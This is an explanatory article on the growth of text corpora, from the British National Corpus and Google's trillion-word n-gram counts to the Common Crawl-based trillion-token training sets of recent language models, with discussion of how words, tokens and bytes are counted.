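# The growth of text corpora for language models, from the British National Corpus to web-scale training sets

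## What a text corpus is and how its size is counted

A text corpus is a collection of text gathered for study or for training a model. Linguists and dictionary publishers built the first large ones to find out how people use words. Developers of language models now build the largest. The British National Corpus (BNC), a sample of British English that a consortium of publishers and universities completed in 1994, holds about 100 million words. Thirty years later, Meta trained its model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). Comparing these figures takes care because the units differ and because developers report several quantities as the size of their data.

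### What a language model does with text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. After "She poured the tea into the", a good model gives "cup" a high probability and "because" a very low one. Training derives these probabilities from a corpus.

The older method, the n-gram model, predicts the next word from counts of short sequences, each n words long. Suppose that "into the" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and that "cup" follows it 20 times. A three-word model then gives "cup" a probability of 2 percent. It makes no use of "tea", which lies outside its three-word window. A longer window would take in "tea", but most sequences of six or seven words never occur even in a large corpus, so the model has no counts for them. More text helps by filling in missing counts. Repeating the same text doesn't help, because it doubles every count and leaves the probabilities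 unchanged.

A neural language model computes its predictions with a network of parameters, which are numbers that start out random and are adjusted by training. For each stretch of text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Words that occur in similar surroundings come to have similar effects inside the network, so the model can make predictions for sequences that it has not seen before. Because each shift is small, a second pass through the same text can still improve the model, up to a point. Developers call the first and longest stage of this process pre-training, and the corpus sizes they publish usually refer to it.

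Loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, averaged over a test text and measured in nats. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6, so lower is better. An average loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent for the right token. Because the average is taken over tokens, dividing the same text into different tokens changes the loss even when the predictions are equally good. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs the same test text and must account for how each model divides it.

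Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, calculates it in *Estimation* as 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs, where an epoch is one full pass through the training set. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four more to work out the adjustments. For Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, Epoch AI records 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens and one epoch, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A separate calculation from the chips' running time gives 7.7 × 10²³, so the rule is a decent approximation where the inputs are public.

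### Words, tokens, bytes and documents

Compilers report the size of a corpus in documents, bytes, words or tokens. The number of documents is the least informative, because a document may be a forum comment or a novel. WebText, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, contains slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, a guide to recording such figures in a database, converts the 40 gigabytes to about 8 billion words, at 200 million English words per gigabyte. At four bytes per token, 40 gigabytes is about 10 billion tokens.

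A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens. In the most common method, byte-pair encoding, the program starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

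Villalobos and colleagues estimated that one token corresponds to about 0.8 English words and about 4 bytes of plain text (95 percent interval 2 to 5). They derived the word figure from 1,000 web pages, on which three older tokenizers averaged between 4.2 and 4.4 characters per token. Words on those pages averaged 5.5 bytes, including the space, and dividing 4.4 by 5.5 gives 0.8 (4.2 would give 0.76). Other measurements on running text are somewhat lower. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, found 1.3 tokens per English word for a recent OpenAI tokenizer, or 0.77 words per token. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 1.44 to 1.48 tokens per word, or just under 0.7 words per token, on a small corpus of speech, subtitles, books and simple encyclopedia articles. Its tokenizers had small vocabularies and so split more words.

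Roberts and colleagues consider the popular figure of 0.75 words per token an oversimplification. They found an average closer to 0.6 for some tokenizers over the 10,000 most frequent English words, and only 0.35 to 0.45 for words drawn at random from a dictionary database. Those averages weight every word equally, though, whereas a few hundred very common words, mostly one token each, make up much of running text. More important for corpus sizes, they also found that on most kinds of text the number of characters per token differs by roughly 20 to 50 percent between the tokenizers with the highest and lowest values. Converting at 0.8 words per token is probably accurate to within about 25 percent for ordinary English prose, which is enough to compare corpora whose sizes differ by factors of thousands.

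Counting words is much less reliable for computer code and for languages written without spaces between words. Code has no well-defined words, since much of it is brackets, indentation and invented names. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Thai puts spaces only between phrases, so whoever counts the words has to decide where each one ends, usually with a dictionary. The Chinese name for Japan, for instance, could be counted as one word or two, because it consists of two characters that separately mean "sun" and "book". Counting bytes avoids this problem but makes sizes hard to compare across languages, because the standard encoding, UTF-8, stores an English letter in one byte and a Chinese character in three.

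The number of tokens per byte also varies. The tokenizer in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) encodes 4.9 bytes of English per token, 3.4 bytes of code and 1.8 bytes of text in Indic scripts. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) describes tokenizers for single languages, and even with these, a Chinese character takes about 0.51 tokens, compared with 0.21 for an English character. A Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English one, so Chinese text is not two and a half times larger in any useful sense.

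Villalobos and colleagues chose tokens as their unit partly because common tokenizers produce similar counts. This is true for English, where Gubler found that modern tokenizers improve on GPT-2's by less than 10 percent. But for Hindi, GPT-2's tokenizer produces 5.5 times as many tokens as Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer does for the same text. The token count of a multilingual training set therefore depends considerably on the tokenizer used.

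The BNC shows how much counts of a single corpus can differ, even in English. *British National Corpus* (Daum, 2003) describes an earlier edition than the British National Corpus' *The BNC in numbers* does. In *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) converted the later edition to plain text to train a neural model and counted it again.

| What is counted | Size | Source |
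|---|---|---|
| Words, earlier edition | 100,106,008 | Daum |
| Words as spelled, XML edition | 96,986,707 | British National Corpus |
| Words plus punctuation, XML edition | 110,691,482 | British National Corpus |
| Words, after looser splitting | about 117.1 million | Samuel and colleagues |
| Tokens from a modern tokenizer | about 132.8 million | Samuel and colleagues |
| Disk space, earlier edition | about 1.5 gigabytes | Daum |
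| Disk space with markup, XML edition | about 5.2 gigabytes | British National Corpus |

The corpus's documentation calls the third of these counts "tokens", in the linguists' sense of words and punctuation marks. The disk-space figures are more misleading. Dividing 5.2 gigabytes by 4 bytes per token gives 1.3 billion tokens, about ten times the true number, because most of the file is grammatical labels and other markup. Web pages pose the same problem. Villalobos and colleagues note that a page with its code and scripts is 10 to 20 times the size of its plain text.

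### Dataset size, tokens seen and raw crawls

Dataset size is the number of tokens in a training set, with each counted once even if the model trains on it repeatedly. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) gives the example of someone who studies 100 bird photographs to learn the species, where the data size is 100 however often the person reviews them. The same page gives the unit for language models as both tokens and words, though the two counts differ by about a quarter. Tokens seen is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. If a developer runs through the whole set evenly, tokens seen equals dataset size times the number of epochs, or passes through the set. Villalobos and colleagues give one to four epochs as typical. The training compute rule uses tokens seen, while dataset size measures how much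 text someone had to collect.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of the two a developer means. Epoch AI's database lists the number of epochs for only 809 of its 3,731 models.

A raw crawl is a third quantity, and usually the largest. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which most open web training sets derive, holds about 130 trillion tokens. Developers discard most of this kind of archive as duplicate or useless text. In an experiment by Marion and colleagues (2023), cited by Villalobos and colleagues, ordinary filtering cut a part of Common Crawl to 20 percent of its original size, and the model did best when trained on only half of what remained, or one tenth of the original text.

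Suppose one developer crawls 10 trillion tokens, keeps 1 trillion after filtering, and trains on those for four epochs. That developer could truthfully report 10 trillion, 1 trillion or 4 trillion tokens. A second developer reports a filtered set of 1 trillion tokens and trains on it once. The two training sets are the same size, but anyone who compares the first developer's crawl with the second's training set will conclude that the first developer had ten times as much data. The first model did process four times as many tokens, which affects its cost and perhaps its quality.

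### Converting the BNC into tokens

At 0.8 words per token, the 100 million words of the BNC come to 125 million tokens. A training set of 15 trillion tokens holds about 120,000 times as much text. *The BNC in numbers* estimates that the corpus, printed in small type on thin paper, would fill about ten metres of shelf. Printed the same way, the training set would fill about 1,200 kilometres.

With the token count from Samuel and colleagues, the ratio is about 113,000 instead of 120,000, so the unit conversion adds little error. Repetition could add more. If a reported 15 trillion were tokens seen over four epochs, the distinct text would be 3.75 trillion tokens and the ratio 30,000. The factor of 0.8 also applies only to English, and large training sets commonly include code and other languages. The texts differ in kind as well. The BNC's compilers selected each of some 4,000 texts and shortened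 long ones for variety, while a web-scale set can contain many near-copies of one passage. The ratio of 120,000 is therefore only a rough comparison of volume. It does not measure the growth of training sets since 1994, because the BNC was not compiled to train a neural model.

### Kinds of evidence

Published records, such as corpus documentation and developers' reports, show what compilers say they gathered and when, but not how the text affected a model, and the developers of some leading models, including GPT-4, have not disclosed their dataset sizes. Researchers can estimate a rate of growth by fitting trends to databases of models, but the error depends on which models are included and how well their details are known. Epoch AI's database covers over 3,700 models and marks as notable those that, for example, improved on the state of the art, were highly cited or cost over a million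 dollars to train, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. A trend through these notable models describes prominent models rather than all of them. Epoch AI also grades its entries by confidence, with 90 percent intervals of a factor of 3 either way for the best grade, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the most speculative. Controlled experiments, in which researchers vary only the text, give the best evidence that more text changes a model's behaviour, but cost usually keeps them well below the size of the largest models. Observing trained models shows what even the largest can do, but it seldom isolates the effect of the text, because these models also differ from their predecessors in parameters, compute and training methods. Forecasting models combine all these kinds of estimates to project when some limit will take effect, and their results can be no more reliable than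 the growth rates and other assumptions they use.

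## From the British National Corpus to trillion-word web counts

Before linguists had computer-searchable corpora, lexicographers worked mostly from intuition and examples they had collected. Grefenstette (2002), in *The WWW as a Resource for Lexicography*, dates the change to the Brown corpus of the 1960s, a sample of one million words of American English. Linguists were still using it forty years later, and it is large enough for studying common grammar, but it is too small for writing a dictionary. A word that occurs once per million words would appear in it about once, and one example is not enough for a reliable entry. Dictionary publishers wanted a much larger corpus, and in 1991 three British publishers began building one.

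### Building the BNC

Oxford University Press started the British National Corpus project, and Longman and Chambers joined it, according to REF's *Public dissemination of the British National Corpus*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research. The other members of the consortium were Oxford University's computing service, a corpus research unit at Lancaster University and the British Library. The *BNC User Reference Guide* records that the Department of Trade and Industry and the Science and Engineering Research Council funded the work from 1991 to 1994. *BNC Design Model Past its Sell-By* (Kilgarriff, Atkins and Rundell, 2007) puts the budget at over a million pounds.

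In April 1991 the partners listed the likely uses of the corpus in a working document. The list included artificial intelligence, natural language processing, speech processing and information retrieval, as well as reference publishing, linguistic research and language teaching. The computing uses were included partly because of the funding. Burnard (2019), who sat on the project's executive committee, recalled in *Achieving comity* that the consortium had to address the interests of the research council's scientists to get government money. He was writing 25 years later, though, and his memory doesn't fully match the document. He remembered language teachers as missing from the intended users, but the 1991 list includes them. Language teachers became the main users within five years of the release.

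The builders set target proportions for each kind of text and then looked for texts to fill them. Three quarters of the written samples were to be informative and one quarter imaginative. Books were to supply 60 percent, periodicals 30 percent and miscellaneous material, such as leaflets, letters and school essays, 10 percent. Library students in Leeds picked about half of the book titles at random from a catalogue of books in print. The project took the other half from bestseller lists, literary prizes, library loan records and university reading collections, with a limit of 120,000 words for any one author. The target length for a book extract was 40,000 words, and no extract exceeds 45,000. Capping the extracts let the builders fit more titles into the same total and limited the influence of any single writer's habits.

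Speech makes up about 10 percent of the British National Corpus, or 10 million words. The partners agreed that speech should ideally make up much more of a general corpus, but recording and transcribing conversation cost far more than acquiring electronic text. For about half of the spoken part, 124 adults from across the United Kingdom recorded their conversations on portable tape recorders for two to seven days. Staff collected the other half at lectures, sermons, council meetings, sales demonstrations and similar occasions.

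One of the publishers converted each text to electronic form. Oxford's computing staff then checked it and sent it to Lancaster, where a program labelled every word with its part of speech. The consortium announced the first general release, for European researchers, in February 1995 (Daum). That edition had 4,124 samples (Burnard, 1996, *Using SGML for Linguistic Analysis*). Nobody has added a text to the corpus since 1994. The second edition, released in 2001, has 4,054 texts and 100,467,090 words, and takes up about 1.5 gigabytes with its markup (British National Corpus, *Design of the corpus*).

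### Why a designed sample stopped at 100 million words

Kilgarriff and his co-authors, one of whom helped write the BNC's design criteria, say that the publishers wanted the largest corpus they could get, which in 1990 meant 100 million words. Cost was the main limit. The budget of over a million pounds comes to at least a penny a word, and at that price a trillion words would cost ten billion pounds. A larger project would have saved little per word, because people had to choose each text, get permission to use it, convert it and check it. Kilgarriff and his co-authors call getting permission the most painful part of the work. Some copyright owners refused and others never answered, even after reminders, so the project had to drop or replace their texts.

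Balance further limited corpus size, because a corpus with fixed proportions can grow only as far as its most expensive category allows. The BNC's builders considered recruiting 1,000 speakers instead of 124 and transcribing 50 to 100 million words, but judged it impossible because of the cost. A corpus of 500 million to a billion words would have needed that much transcription to keep speech at 10 percent. They could have enlarged the corpus at any time with cheap newspaper text, but that would have changed the proportions they had designed.

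The successor to the BNC suggests that cost was not the only reason for stopping at 100 million words. In *The Written British National Corpus 2014*, Brezina, Hawtin and McEnery (2021) describe a second corpus of the same size, which their team at Lancaster started on a small budget and without commercial partners. By then text was easy to obtain, and new exceptions in UK copyright law allowed copying for non-commercial research. They kept the old size because they wanted to measure how British English had changed by comparing the two corpora, and a matched sample is more useful for that than a larger one.

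### Hand-labelled corpora and the Workshop on Very Large Corpora

Researchers in language processing kept to small corpora for a different reason. Many of their programs learned from text that people had labelled by hand. The usual source was the Penn Treebank, first released in 1992, in which annotators had marked the grammatical class of each word and the structure of each sentence. Banko and Brill observed in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* that it was still the standard training corpus for several much-studied tasks in 2001. They also found that the average training corpus in papers from the Workshop on Very Large Corpora, a yearly meeting of the field, had hardly changed in size between 1995 and 2000. By some estimates the web already held over 500 billion readily accessible words, or 5,000 times as many as the BNC. Banko and Brill give neither the average corpus sizes nor the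 source of the web estimate, so their paper is better evidence of the field's habits than of the exact gap between its corpora and the web.

Their estimate of what labelling would cost helps to explain those habits. If a program labelled a billion words with 95 percent accuracy and a person checked the result, taking 5 seconds to confirm a correct label and 15 seconds to fix a wrong one, the checking would average 5.5 seconds a word. That is about 1.5 million hours, or 15 million dollars at 10 dollars an hour. If software could find all the errors and nothing else, the cost would fall to about 2 million dollars, and if each correction also fixed ten similar errors, to 200,000. Nobody had such software in 2001, so the realistic figure was 15 million.

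Banko and Brill avoided the cost of labelling data by hand by choosing a task in which well-edited text already contains the answers. Their programs had to pick the right word from a commonly confused pair, such as "weather" and "whether", and a correct sentence shows which one belongs there. This let them assemble a billion words of training text from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and their programs were still improving when trained on all of it. Language models have the same advantage because the text itself supplies the next word they must learn to predict. An n-gram model can therefore use as much text as its developer can find and store.

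Newswire was one of the first large sources of text. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), an organisation in Philadelphia that distributes language data to researchers, published newswire in its Gigaword collections, named for a billion words. *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, by Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen, used parts of the English Gigaword of 2011 from seven news services, including Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press, the New York Times and Xinhua. A news service produces electronic text every day, and one agreement can cover years of it, so a newswire corpus avoids most of the BNC's costs, but it contains only journalism.

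### The argument over the web as a corpus

Linguists disagreed about whether the web could count as a corpus. Nobody had designed it or could say what it was a sample of. It changed daily and contained many duplicate pages, pages that mixed languages, and documents with hardly any connected text. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette responded in a 2003 editorial for an issue of the journal *Computational Linguistics* on the subject. *The ‘body’ and the ‘web’* recounts that they asked whether a given corpus is good for a given task, setting aside the question of what a corpus is.

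The web helped most with rare and recent words, because it was larger than the BNC and up to date. *Min(d)ing English language data on the Web* gives the example of a linguist who wants to know if "Taliban" takes a singular or a plural verb. A search of 56 million words of Cobuild, another dictionary publisher's corpus, returned some 40 matches, but only four showed the verb's number, three plural and one singular. The BNC was even less useful, and its size was only part of the problem. Nearly all its texts date from before 1994, the year the movement emerged, so a BNC ten times as large from the same years would hardly have helped.

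Linguists who still wanted a balanced corpus tried to get one from the web. They sent random pairs of ordinary words to a search engine, downloaded the pages it returned and discarded those with little connected text. According to Kilgarriff and colleagues, by 2007 a researcher could have a corpus of 100 million words built to order in a few weeks. They estimated that Google's search engine gave access to 80,000 times as much text, or about 8 trillion words, and concluded that the BNC's design no longer suited new projects. They thought the committee that chose the BNC's proportions had been reasonable but could not have been objective, and that the cost of each kind of text in 1990 had influenced its choices.

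### Counting a trillion words

Companies that built translation and speech recognition systems had less interest in balance. In August 2006, Franz and Brants announced in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that Google had counted word sequences in 1,024,908,267,229 words of text from public web pages. They wrote that earlier models based on such counts had usually used a few billion words at most. The LDC released the counts that September as Web 1T 5-gram, on six DVDs.

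The release contains counts rather than text. "Serve as the initial" appears 5,331 times and "serve as the input" 1,323 times, so a model based on four-word sequences estimates that "initial" is four times as likely as "input" to follow "serve as the". Even the more frequent sequence occurs only about once in 190 million words. If it were equally common in British books and newspapers, the BNC would be more likely to lack it than to contain it.

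Counting made this scale possible partly because it takes little computation per word. For each word it reads, a program that collects sequences of up to five words adds one to five totals, one for the word alone, one for the pair it completes, and so on up to the five-word sequence. Training Llama 2 70B, by contrast, takes 420 billion operations per token, by the rule of six operations per parameter.

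Counting is also easy to divide among machines. Each machine counts the sequences in its own share of the text, and then the partial counts for a given sequence go to one machine, which adds them. The order of addition makes no difference, so the machines do not have to wait for each other while they count. With twice as many machines, a company can count roughly twice as much text in the same time.

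Turning the counts into probabilities was harder. A model that gave a probability of zero to every sequence missing from its corpus would reject many good sentences, so smoothing methods move some probability to these unseen sequences. The standard method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, subtracts a little from each count and redistributes it, in amounts that depend on how many sequences occur only once or twice. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, introduced Stupid Backoff, which takes less computation. If the full sequence occurs in the corpus, its score is its count divided by the count of the same sequence without its last word. If it doesn't occur, the program drops the earliest word, scores the shorter sequence in the same way and multiplies the result by a fixed weight. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language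 Modeling* (2013) points out that these scores are not true probabilities, because they don't add up to one. A translation system can still use them to rank candidate sentences.

Brants and colleagues used this method to train models with up to 300 billion distinct sequences on up to 2 trillion tokens. They found that the method's quality approached that of Kneser-Ney as the amount of text grew. Models of this size did not fit in the memory of one computer, so developers spread them over a cluster or kept them on disk. In 2009 the LDC released a second set of Google counts, for ten other European languages, with about 100 billion tokens per language.

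Outside Google, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen reached a similar size in 2014 with Common Crawl. They extracted 35 tebibytes of plain text from about 8 billion pages crawled in 2012 and 2013, and a language identifier classed two thirds of it as English. They then used hashes to group identical lines and kept one copy of each, which removed about 80 percent of the English text and left 975 billion tokens. "Add to" had occurred as a line by itself 1.4 billion times, and "Share" 816 million times. They also built a language model with full Kneser-Ney smoothing from 535 billion tokens in 8.2 days on a single machine, which showed that large models no longer required a company's data centre.

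The totals from 2006 and 2014 look the same but probably describe very different amounts of distinct text. Google did not remove duplicates before counting its trillion tokens in 2006. If four fifths of them were also repeats, the distinct text came to about 200 billion tokens, and the 2014 collection was nearly five times as large. In the sample that Franz and Brants published, "ceramics company" is followed 4,432 times by an exclamation mark and 133 times by a comma. A slogan on thousands of near-identical pages is a more likely cause than the way people normally write about ceramics companies.

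Tokens in these web collections are words and punctuation marks, so the factor of 0.8 words per token does not apply. About one in eight such tokens in the BNC is a punctuation mark, and the table assumes the same share for the web collections.

| Corpus | Year | Size as reported | Size in words | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown corpus | 1960s | 1 million words | 1 million | Balanced sample of American English |
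| Penn Treebank | 1992 | about 1 million words in the commonly used part | about 1 million | Mainly newspaper articles, labelled by hand |
| BNC, second edition | 2001 (texts collected 1991–1994) | 100,467,090 words | 100 million | Balanced sample of British English, with permissions |
| Corpus of Banko and Brill | 2001 | 1 billion words | 1 billion | News, abstracts, government transcripts, literature |
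| Web 1T 5-gram | 2006 | 1,024,908,267,229 tokens | about 0.9 trillion | Public web pages, duplicates included |
| Largest model of Brants and colleagues | 2007 | up to 2 trillion tokens | up to about 1.8 trillion | Web pages |
| Web 1T, ten European languages | 2009 | about 1 trillion tokens in all | about 0.9 trillion | Public web pages |
| English counts of Buck and colleagues | 2014 | 975 billion tokens | about 0.9 trillion | Common Crawl, repeated lines removed |

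### Sources, balance and permissions

The BNC manual lists the source of every text, and each file opens with a description of its text. Some details are missing, such as the author's age for three quarters of the written words, but there is enough information to show where the sample departs from its design. In the 2007 edition, imaginative writing makes up 19 percent of the written words instead of the planned 25, and publishers in the south of England supplied two thirds of the written words. Researchers can correct for these imbalances, or at least avoid conclusions that depend on them.

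Web 1T has no documents, dates or authors, so a user who suspects that one website has inflated a count cannot check. The LDC's catalogue entry, *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1* (Brants and Franz, 2006), describes the source only as publicly accessible web pages. Google also left out every sequence that occurred fewer than 40 times, which removed most sequences. The release has 1.2 billion five-word sequences, while Buck and colleagues, who kept even those that occurred once, counted 264 billion in a slightly smaller corpus. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the standard method, needs the missing low counts, so other researchers could not use it on Google's data. Common Crawl improved on this because anyone can download the pages and process them differently.

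Corpora stopped being balanced when their compilers stopped selecting texts. Brezina and colleagues list "practicality bias", the overrepresentation of texts that are easy to obtain, among the ways a corpus can misrepresent a language. The BNC had some of this bias, as its small share of speech shows. A web crawl contains only texts that are easy to obtain, and it includes almost no private conversation, the kind of language that people produce most. This may matter little for a translation system that works on news and web pages, but it rules out many of the comparisons between kinds of English for which linguists built the BNC.

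The BNC's builders sent a standard letter to the copyright owners of the texts they selected. Neither Google's announcement nor the paper on the Common Crawl counts mentions asking the owners of web pages for permission. In 2007 Kilgarriff and colleagues called the copyright status of the web "a legal quagmire", with search companies copying billions of documents every day. Publishing counts instead of text may have reduced Google's legal risk, although its announcement doesn't give this as a reason. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *User License Agreement for Web 1T 5-gram Version 1* allowed organisations to use the counts only for education and research in language and barred them from passing the counts on.

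## Training sets of neural language models since 2013

Early neural language models were trained on much less text than the n-gram models built from web text. In 2007, Brants and colleagues trained n-gram models on up to 2 trillion tokens. In the years after 2013, many neural models were trained on a version of the Penn Treebank with about 930,000 tokens, roughly two million times fewer. Neural training sets did not reach the 2007 scale until 2020.

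### The fall in scale after n-gram models

In Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes for notable models, 21 of the 55 entries from 2013 to 2018 match the size of one of three small public sets. Eight match the Penn Treebank, nine match WikiText-2 (2 million tokens) and four match WikiText-103 (about 100 million). Salesforce researchers made the two WikiText sets in 2016 from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated highly.

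The main reason for these sizes was the amount of computation that training required. Counting needs only a few additions per word, whereas a University of Cambridge model of December 2015 took 5.9 × 10¹⁵ operations to train on the Penn Treebank. That is about 6 billion operations per token, partly because training went over the same text many times. At that rate, a trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × 10²¹ operations, and Epoch AI lists only one language model before July 2019 that used that many. Using more machines would have helped less than it did with counting, because most of these models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and need the result of each step before they can start the next.

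Small sets also made models easy to compare, because when two researchers train and test on the same text, a difference in loss comes from the design of their models. Easy comparison mattered even to companies that could train on more text. In September 2016 Google presented a translation system trained on hundreds of billions of words, and two months later its research group Google Brain published a model trained on the Penn Treebank.

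GNMT, Google's translation system, was the one expensive exception. Epoch AI lists its training set at 390 billion words, which must be an estimate, because Google reported only that its internal data were two to three orders of magnitude larger than the public sets for the same pair of languages. Google had a reason to pay for the training because translation was already a product with many users. It also had the necessary text, sentences paired with their translations.

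Word2vec, which Google published in 2013, was trained on 33 billion words, which was possible because it did little computation per word. It gives each word a list of numbers and adjusts them to help predict the neighbouring words, with no further layers of parameters in between. According to Epoch AI's figures, this took about 1.2 million operations per word, some 5,000 times fewer than the Cambridge model needed per token. The resulting lists were useful for finding similar words, but word2vec could not judge or write a sentence.

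### Books, Wikipedia and links from Reddit

The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, processes all the tokens of a passage at the same time during training instead of one after another, so a developer with more chips can get through more text. Developers also began to pre-train one model on general text and then adapt it to many tasks, such as answering questions or classifying reviews, with a small number of labelled examples for each. This gave them a reason to want more general text, because the same text was now useful for all of these tasks.

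OpenAI trained GPT-1 in 2018 on about 7,000 unpublished books, roughly a billion words in total. It chose books because they contain long continuous passages, from which a model can learn how distant parts of a text relate. Google's BERT, released four months later, combined the same collection with English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words in total. BERT learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, but it needs the same kind of text. Both developers had enough computing power to reuse their text many times. OpenAI went through its books 100 times, and Google went through its set about 40 times, so BERT processed some 130 billion tokens.

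For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI looked for a larger source of readable text. It rejected Common Crawl because too many of the pages were unintelligible. Instead, it took the pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three more votes for than against. The votes were a free check that somebody had found the page worth reading, whereas the BNC's builders had paid people to choose texts. The result, WebText, held about 10 billion tokens, a hundredth of Google's 2006 count. It could not grow much further, since Reddit users had linked to only a small part of the web.

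### Common Crawl

Gil Elbaz, an entrepreneur who had worked at Google, founded the non-profit Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and small firms a large copy of the web, which until then only search companies had. The organisation runs a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. It now releases a new crawl about once a month, usually with two to three billion pages. Anyone can download the crawls for free, either as original pages with their code or as extracted plain text.

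The archive is a sample of the web. The crawler cannot reach pages that require a login, and it favours sites that many others link to. Site owners can also use a robots.txt file to ask the crawler not to visit. Successive crawls revisit many of the same pages, so the archive has much less distinct text than its size suggests. Epoch AI puts the total at hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, which is higher than Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 130 trillion tokens.

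Buck and colleagues were among the first to use Common Crawl for language models, publishing n-gram counts from it in 2014. In the same year a Stanford group used 42 billion tokens of it to train GloVe, a set of word vectors similar to word2vec's. Developers of larger neural models mostly avoided Common Crawl until October 2019, when Google released T5. Google's researchers took the April 2019 crawl and removed unsuitable pages and lines with simple rules, such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark, so no one had to vote on pages or read them. The cleaned set, C4, held about 750 gigabytes, or some 190 billion tokens, and was nearly 20 times the size of WebText.

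A year later Google applied similar rules to 71 monthly crawls and 101 languages for mT5, a multilingual version of T5. The resulting set held about 6.3 trillion tokens, more than the largest n-gram training set of 2007. The model processed only about 1 trillion of them, so text was no longer the scarce input, at least for a developer willing to use whatever text was on the web.

Common Crawl became the main source because it removed most of the work of collecting text. A developer who wants several times more text can process more months of the archive instead of running a crawler or choosing texts one at a time. Processing the archive well still takes skill and computation, and developers do it in very different ways, but they all start from the same free text.

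### From GPT-3 to Llama 3

OpenAI returned to Common Crawl for GPT-3 in 2020. It processed 41 monthly crawls, from 2016 to 2019, and trained a program to recognise pages that resembled WebText and a few other trusted sources. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or 410 billion tokens. Two collections of books, an enlarged WebText and Wikipedia brought the total to 499 billion tokens.

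OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than the dataset contained, but repeated some of the text because it drew more heavily on the sources it considered better. It used the Wikipedia text more than three times, but used less than half of the Common Crawl text. Nearly all later developers have weighted their sources in a similar way, so the number of tokens used in training is rarely a simple multiple of dataset size.

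OpenAI did not release this training set. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, built the Pile as an open alternative and published it at the turn of 2021. It combined 22 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court opinions, computer code, books and a filtered part of Common Crawl. EleutherAI later trained its Pythia models on about 300 billion tokens of it. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes this as just under one pass through the original Pile and gives the size of the deduplicated version as 207 billion tokens. Nearly a third of the original collection therefore consisted of repeats.

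The next large increase came from using more of an existing collection. DeepMind, Google's sister company, had assembled about 2.35 trillion tokens from web pages, books, news and code, and trained its model Gopher on 300 billion of them in 2021. In March 2022 it trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same collection with a similar amount of compute. Experiments had convinced its researchers that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used, and other developers soon began using more text relative to model size.

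Meta published LLaMA in February 2023. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, all from public sources, and 82 percent of the training data came from Common Crawl. The paper listed each source and its share, so others could assemble a similar set, and several did. In 2024 Hugging Face published FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. It was as large as the largest training sets then in use, and anyone with enough storage could download it.

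Llama 3, which Meta released that April, was trained on a little over 15 trillion tokens, seven times as many as Llama 2 nine months earlier. Developers had begun to use models to select training text. Meta used Llama 2 to rate the quality of sample documents, then trained faster programs on those ratings to sort the rest. For the larger version released that July, Meta reported a mixture of about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in languages other than English.

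### The largest disclosed sets of 2025 and 2026

Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, twice as many tokens as its predecessor. Part of the increase came from text that one of Alibaba's image-reading models extracted from PDF documents. Other Alibaba models generated textbooks, exercises and code. That same month, Meta reported more than 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4, but this count included images and video.

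Disclosed sizes have changed little since. DeepSeek gives "more than 32T" tokens for its V4 models of 2026, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* puts the larger of the two at 33 trillion. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on 30 trillion, according to *MAI-Thinking-1*, finisky's blog post on the company's technical report. NVIDIA gives more than 20 trillion for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a much smaller model. These are among the largest figures published in 2026, and all are below Qwen3's. Developers who don't publish figures may well have used larger training sets.

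The composition of training sets has changed more than their size. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* reports that over 8 trillion of these, nearly half, were synthetic, meaning that models had written or rewritten the text. Developers also reuse one another's data. About 70 percent of the training text for the Korean model described in *Motif 3* (2026) came from the Nemotron sets, which NVIDIA had prepared and published.

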